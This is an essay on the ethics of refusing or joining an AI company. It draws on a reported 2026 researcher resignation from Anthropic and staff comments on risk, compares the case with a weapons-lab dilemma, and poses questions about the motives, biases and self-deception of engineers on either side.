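People who publicly explain why they left an AI company, or why they work for one, mostly talk about the companies and the race between them, and say little about their own feelings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had grasped it, but were locked in a race because they did not trust any rival to act as responsibly.

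Coxon told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected it would have to, because a company under pressure to race must cut corners. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

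Two of his colleagues then publicly supported him and kept their jobs. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow down automated AI development.

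According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Paddo concludes that the dispute was never about the facts. That seems right about the size of the danger, but Amodei and Coxon may well disagree about what in fact happens when a worried person leaves.

Some people refuse privately. A machine learning expert in Samin's thread had decided about ten years earlier not to help make AI more capable, and couldn't say what difference this had made. The expert had come up with several good ideas years before others did, but might have carried them out badly. On the other hand, the expert might have sped OpenAI up by 2% just by asking good questions over lunch there. A private refusal is also unlikely to persuade anyone else to refuse.

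Carlsmith had agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for what he published about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely as long as he spoke for himself. If he could no longer write as he wanted to, he said, he would treat this as a strong reason to leave. He also thought that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race by itself, and wished he were more confident that it would.

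### George and the AI engineer

George's post at the weapons laboratory is the older debate's closest parallel to a job at an AI company, but the two differ in important ways.

| | George | An engineer at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the work | Weapons meant to kill people | Products meant to be useful, with a danger that the company hopes to avoid |
| Certainty | The story guarantees that the laboratory will stay open and the rival will get the post | Nobody knows how great the danger is or whom the company would hire instead |
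| Scale | The victims of a possible war | Possibly everyone |
| The zealous rival | One man, whose zeal alarms the older chemist | An unknown applicant, and several competing companies |
| Effect of accepting | Probably slows the research | Probably speeds it up, though safety work may also reduce the danger |

George's refusal is easier to defend than an AI engineer's because his laboratory aims to make something for killing people. An AI company aims to make a safe and useful machine, so her objection is to the risk that it will fail. Many people who would never design a nerve gas would accept some risks, so she has to explain why this one is too great.

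George's refusal would probably speed up the research he hates, but if a talented engineer refuses to work for an AI company, its models may improve a little more slowly. An act-utilitarian who thinks George must accept could therefore think the engineer should refuse. The case for refusing is clearest for someone like Coxon, whose job was to help train more powerful models. For Nadia, who would work on safety, the gain from refusing is smaller, and she might do some good by accepting.

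Nadia's rival is also less alarming than George's. The older chemist knows who will get the post if George refuses, and has reason to fear that man's zeal. Nadia knows nothing about the next applicant, who may be just as careful as she is. Her real fear is of a careless company, and joining a careful one doesn't take anybody's place at the careless one.

Scale increases both the possible good and the possible harm of either choice, so it doesn't settle which one she should make. But it does make it harder to say that only her peace of mind is at stake, whichever she chooses.

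George also had no other job to go to, and his children were suffering. An engineer whom a leading AI company wants to hire can usually find decent work elsewhere, so she asks less of her family by refusing than George did. Needing the salary is also a weaker excuse for her to join.

### Four questions for someone who refuses

Nadia can imagine different facts to find out whether she believes the work is wrong or merely dislikes the thought of it. If she would happily do the same programming for a company whose AI reads X-rays, the programming isn't what repels her. If she would drop her objection once independent inspectors had shown the dangerous model to be safe, she was objecting to the danger, and a critic has to argue with her about that. But some people may agree that they ought to join, find no reason against it, and still be unable to send the application. It would be fair to call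 them squeamish, like the medical student who couldn't make the first cut. The charge doesn't fit Coxon, who made checkable claims about two companies.

It is harder to know whether someone refuses for the sake of the people at risk or to protect an image of herself, though even a vain person may be right to refuse. As with the prison doctors, the best evidence of her motive is what she does next. A critic can reasonably suspect that motive if she talks about extinction, turns down the job and never thinks about the problem again. Coxon gave up valuable shares, which makes vanity a less likely motive, though he kept his shares in OpenAI and paddo counted 169 million views of his announcement. Vanity also seems less likely in the expert who stopped quietly and got no applause.

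Someone who refuses may say that her calculation isn't reliable enough to override an aversion that usually serves people well. Smart himself allowed that a person who doubts her calculation may do better to keep the rule. Calculations about AI are also sensitive to their assumptions. The Anthropic employee's 25% chance of a terrible mistake would be acceptable if the possible good were as great as the possible harm, but not if the harm were more than three times as great as the good. But the critic's opponent in Samin's thread shared Greene's worry about unfamiliar problems, and doubted that ordinary moral rules would hold up in a situation so unlike the ones they developed in. The critic answered that people also found ethical lines for behaviour on web forums, which were new once. A rule against gambling with strangers' lives is much older than AI, and seems a reasonable place to start.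 Still, refusing involves uncertainty too, because it rests on a guess about what the company will do without her.

Trolley research is of little use to a critic here, because writing code at a desk involves no personal force. If Nadia feels horror at it, she has had to think about what the code might do to people she will never meet. This suggests that distance is more likely to make people feel too little about such work than too much. A critic can still ask whether her aversion depends on the size of the risk. If she would object just as strongly to a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster as to one in ten, she may be reacting to the company's name, or to what her friends would think. Refusing to pay for a chatbot can raise the same doubt, because the feeling of being tainted stays the same however little the payment does. She might reply that a small act can remind her of what she believes,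 but that reason concerns her own character, so it brings back the suspicion of self-indulgence.

### The same questions for someone who joins

Willingness to build dangerous AI needs as much explaining as reluctance does. If Nadia accepts the job, it may be because she believes it is right or just because she wants it. Carlsmith's example of a bad justification is that other people will build it anyway, "and I want to be part of the action". His own argument also relies on the premise that others will build it anyway, so an outsider can't use that premise to tell a good justification from a bad one. Excitement about the work is no evidence that it is safe, just as nausea in the dissecting room was no evidence that dissection was wrong. Carlsmith wrote that part of him was excited, and that another part felt heavier because he did not think humanity was ready for what it was doing.

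People who join can flatter themselves too. Nadia may enjoy being the realist who does the hard thing while her more scrupulous colleagues refuse. She could ask whether she would be glad if someone more careful got the job, and whether she would be relieved if a treaty closed the company. If either would disappoint her, she cares about more than the people at risk. In some circles people admire refusal instead, and there she should be more suspicious of a wish to refuse.

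Money can affect the calculation. One person in the ChatGPT discussion remembered becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google, and slowly growing cynical again after leaving. Owning shares in an AI company can similarly lower an employee's estimate of risk. Mills found that Anthropic employees have to stay for six months before they receive any shares, which could make this worse, because someone who begins to have doubts in the fourth month has a strong reason to put off thinking about them until the seventh. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave, or to see the shares lose their value. This would make it easier to act on a change of mind, but it doesn't show that his present estimate is unbiased.

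Nadia should also be careful about taking comfort from how normal the job feels. An engineer could feel calm while adding to a danger greater than any weapon George might have made. Even people who understand the danger can feel this calm. Marks said that the more senior employees at AI companies are, the more worried they are, and many of them still go to work the next morning.
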